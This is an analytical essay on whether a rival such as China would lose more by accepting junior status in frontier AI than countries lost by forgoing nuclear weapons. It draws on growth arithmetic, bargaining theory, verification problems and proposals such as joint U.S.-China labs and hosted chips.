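West Germany and Japan overtook Britain and France economically without the bomb. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) explains that AI is different because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and income it might produce, whereas a country that builds fewer warheads can spend the money on housing or hospitals.

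A junior state would also give up military strength. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects power outside the nuclear field to depend on drone production, AI and its infrastructure, training data, and a government's ability to use them well. A junior state might keep its drone factories and still lose to an opponent whose AI chose targets faster. Better AI could also help the leader break into the junior state's computers. Falling behind in AI might therefore weaken a state's economy, research, intelligence and military at the same time.

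### A gap that compounds

The gap might also grow every year. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that once AI and robots can do most work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which produce more output, so growth keeps speeding up. Without trade or copying between countries, the largest economy would then pull steadily further ahead. Forethought calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.

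An income gap between countries can widen greatly over time. In 1800, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, according to Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation.

Suppose two economies each produce 100 a year. The leader uses frontier AI and grows at 8 per cent a year, while the junior state grows at 3 per cent. After 20 years the leader produces 466 and the junior state 181, about 39 per cent as much. To make them equal, the leader would have to hand over 143 that year, about 31 per cent of its output. That share would be 11 per cent after five years and 19 per cent after ten, and would slowly approach half. By comparison, few rich countries have ever met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

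The junior might settle for less than equality. If its own programme would have given it 5 per cent growth, it would need about 18 per cent of the leader's output in year 20 to be no worse off. The example also leaves out the extra growth the junior would get from investing the payments well. But even 18 per cent is far more than any government pays a rival.

The junior state would become less able to enforce payment as the amount owed grew. In the first year, the two states would be nearly equal, the leader would owe about 2 per cent of its output, and the junior could restart its own programme if the leader didn't pay. By year 20, the leader would save nearly a third of its output by defaulting, and the junior would have a much smaller economy and no frontier laboratories.

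Political scientists have studied this problem with territory in place of AI. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states dividing land, where each state's share determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. If extra land improves those odds only slightly, the states settle on a stable division. If it improves them a lot, the weaker state gives up nearly all its land in a series of small concessions, because it prefers each one to fighting.

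In Fearon's model, states avoid war as long as power shifts smoothly. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift can lead to war even when both sides know each other's strength and would be better off with a deal. Because the rising side cannot commit to honoring that deal once it is stronger, the declining side may prefer to fight now. If AI creates sudden jumps in power, a rival has reason to refuse junior status at the start, while it still can.

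Good intentions would not remove the problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It points out that even if the leaders stay the same, their aims may change once they have overwhelming power. Sacrifices made now to show restraint prove little, because an aggressive government would also make them to keep its rivals quiet until it was ready.

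### Would a nuclear arsenal still protect the junior?

A rival with nuclear weapons might fear that better AI would let the leader find and destroy those weapons, or shoot down any that survived. The rival would then lose security it already has, a loss no ally accepted by joining the NPT.

Fearon thinks this unlikely. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stocks almost simultaneously, using thousands of parts never tested together. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. On this view, even a huge economic lead would not let one nuclear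 power conquer another.

I find this persuasive about invasion, but a government might not want to risk its survival on it. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken today's forces and start an expensive race to restore them. In the same volume, Karl Mueller adds that a leader who merely believes a rival is close to a disarming strike may attack first.

Nuclear weapons would also be of little use in making the United States deliver what it owed. China could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but hardly over a late payment or a model that the United States had switched off.

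### Why hedging would be difficult

A nuclear hedge like Japan's lasts because a bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city today. An AI laboratory that stopped work in 2026 would have little to offer in 2031 if everyone else had carried on. To keep a similar hedge in AI, the junior state would need recent experience at the frontier, which the leader would be asking it to give up.

Copying the leader would only partly help a junior state catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's discoveries. The follower needs 12 months to catch up even if the leader stops completely, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. The figures are illustrative, but a junior state that had closed its own laboratories would presumably take longer.

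A supply cutoff could also take effect much faster in AI than in the nuclear trade. A power reactor usually runs for a year or more on the fuel already in it, whereas a company can cut off access to a model on its own servers in minutes. The company could also read what the junior state's ministries and laboratories were asking the model. A downloaded copy avoids both dangers but gradually goes out of date.

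### Harder to inspect

Nuclear inspectors measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector that distinguished permitted missiles from banned ones by the neutrons they emitted. Nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system might do. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Fearon, add that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Ferguson thinks reliable inspection of AI is nearly impossible.

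This may be too pessimistic about the largest systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Mauricio Baker, who argues that by concentrating on chips, inspectors could reduce the problem to one they have handled before. Counting chips could show whether a junior state had kept its promise to stay small, but it would do much less to show that the leader was sharing its best model.

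### The case that sharing is cheap

The payments in the example are based on the junior growing slowly because it lacks AI. But Goldstein and Salib point out that a model is only computer code, which a government can copy for almost nothing. If the leader shared its models promptly, the junior might grow nearly as fast as the leader, and there would be little gap to pay for. Nuclear suppliers never had anything this valuable that they could share at so little cost.

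The junior would still need chips to run the models. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) in Foreign Affairs. The Americans would have to hand over about three-sevenths of theirs to split the combined total equally. That would be expensive, though a junior could benefit a good deal from a smaller share.

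The leader might also be unable to keep its discoveries to itself. Forethought notes that OpenAI made o1, an early reasoning model, easier for other developers to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph. American AI companies would want to sell to foreign factories, which would learn to make the new machines. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop such copying.

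The United States has begun to make some effort to stop others from copying its AI models. A paper from Fudan University describes a White House memorandum that accuses groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training new models on their answers. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to stop once AI does the research, because no human researchers would know the secrets. That is possible, but American and Chinese models are still close in ability.

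If rivals could quickly copy the leader's AI advances, they would lose much less by accepting junior status. The leader would also have less reason to offer them anything in return, since they would never be far behind.

The benefits of junior status in AI could be very large even if unequal. Civil nuclear power, by comparison, supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. In the growth example, a leader that paid only 5 per cent of its output in year 20 would raise the junior's income by about 13 per cent. A poor country with no hope of building frontier AI would be foolish to refuse that out of pride, but a country that could build its own would give up more by accepting.

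### Fear and defeat

Both sides may also fear AI itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to stop developing superintelligence. In the earlier example, suppose the rival's own programme added a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that wiped out its value. The programme would then be worth 80 instead of 100, and the rival could accept the same offer if the benefits had a 56 per cent chance of continuing.

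A junior position would provide this safety only if the leader slowed down too. If the leader kept racing, the junior would have given up its programme and still faced much of the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that countries may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, because they think letting the other side get there first would be worse still. Fear of the danger is therefore a stronger reason for both sides to slow down than for one side to promise to stay behind.

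In Fearon's model, a state that would almost certainly lose a war gives up its sovereignty without fighting to avoid the damage. This is the strongest reason to think that a proud government might accept very poor terms. But China has nuclear weapons and competitive AI models, so it is not in that position now. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange in which a counterpart in Beijing, told how Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear cooperation after the Cuban crisis, replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

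### What the answer depends on

Whether junior status in AI is a greater sacrifice than giving up the bomb depends most on whether a country that stops frontier research falls further behind or can keep up by copying. If it can keep up, junior status might be the smaller sacrifice, because the country would get most of the economic benefit and avoid most of the expense. If the gap compounds, the payments needed to compensate the country soon become too large for it to rely on.

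A government that expects to catch up with the leader on its own will demand far more in return for accepting junior status than one that expects to lose, and both sides have reason to exaggerate their prospects. The danger of AI is a reason to accept junior status only if the deal also makes the leader's work safer.

I suspect that a rival as capable as China would lose more by accepting junior status in AI than by forgoing nuclear weapons, and that most other countries would lose less. There is only weak evidence that a lead in AI compounds, but a government asked to give up its programme permanently has to worry that it might.

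### Expiry dates, joint control and stakes

Expiry dates helped Iran accept limits in 2015 and made the NPT easier to sign. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave on four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. However, companies could spend the last months preparing to race.

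How much an expiry date helps a junior state depends on the state's position when the date arrives. In the growth example, the junior state would have 62 per cent of the leader's output after ten years and could then compete freely. A short term that permits some research would protect it much better than a long term that permits none.

Short terms may suit the leader too. Gan studies a pause by both countries in which computing power doubles every six months, so either country could pull ahead faster by cheating as the pause goes on. In his main example, they can sustain the pause for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, they cannot sustain it at all.

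Joint control would deal with the junior's fear more directly. Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to merge two of their best laboratories, make the merged laboratory the best in the world, and split the computing power for running its models roughly equally. Each country would then have the best model and the means to use it, unless one side was secretly building something better. The leader might object to giving up its lead, and would also have less warning of cheating. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

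A leader that refused equality could let the junior state hold something valuable. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would give the junior state some power to punish a breach, which a promise of money would not.

The junior's stake would have to keep growing. If computing power doubled every six months, chips that made up 20 per cent of the leader's total today would make up about 1 per cent in two years. Patell and Guest also warn that a powerful leader might take the chips back by force, and that no American government is likely to accept such an arrangement today. A junior could reduce the risk of seizure by keeping the chips on its own soil, along with copies of the models and engineers who knew how to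 run them. But it would then have much of what it needed to restart its own programme, at the leader's expense.
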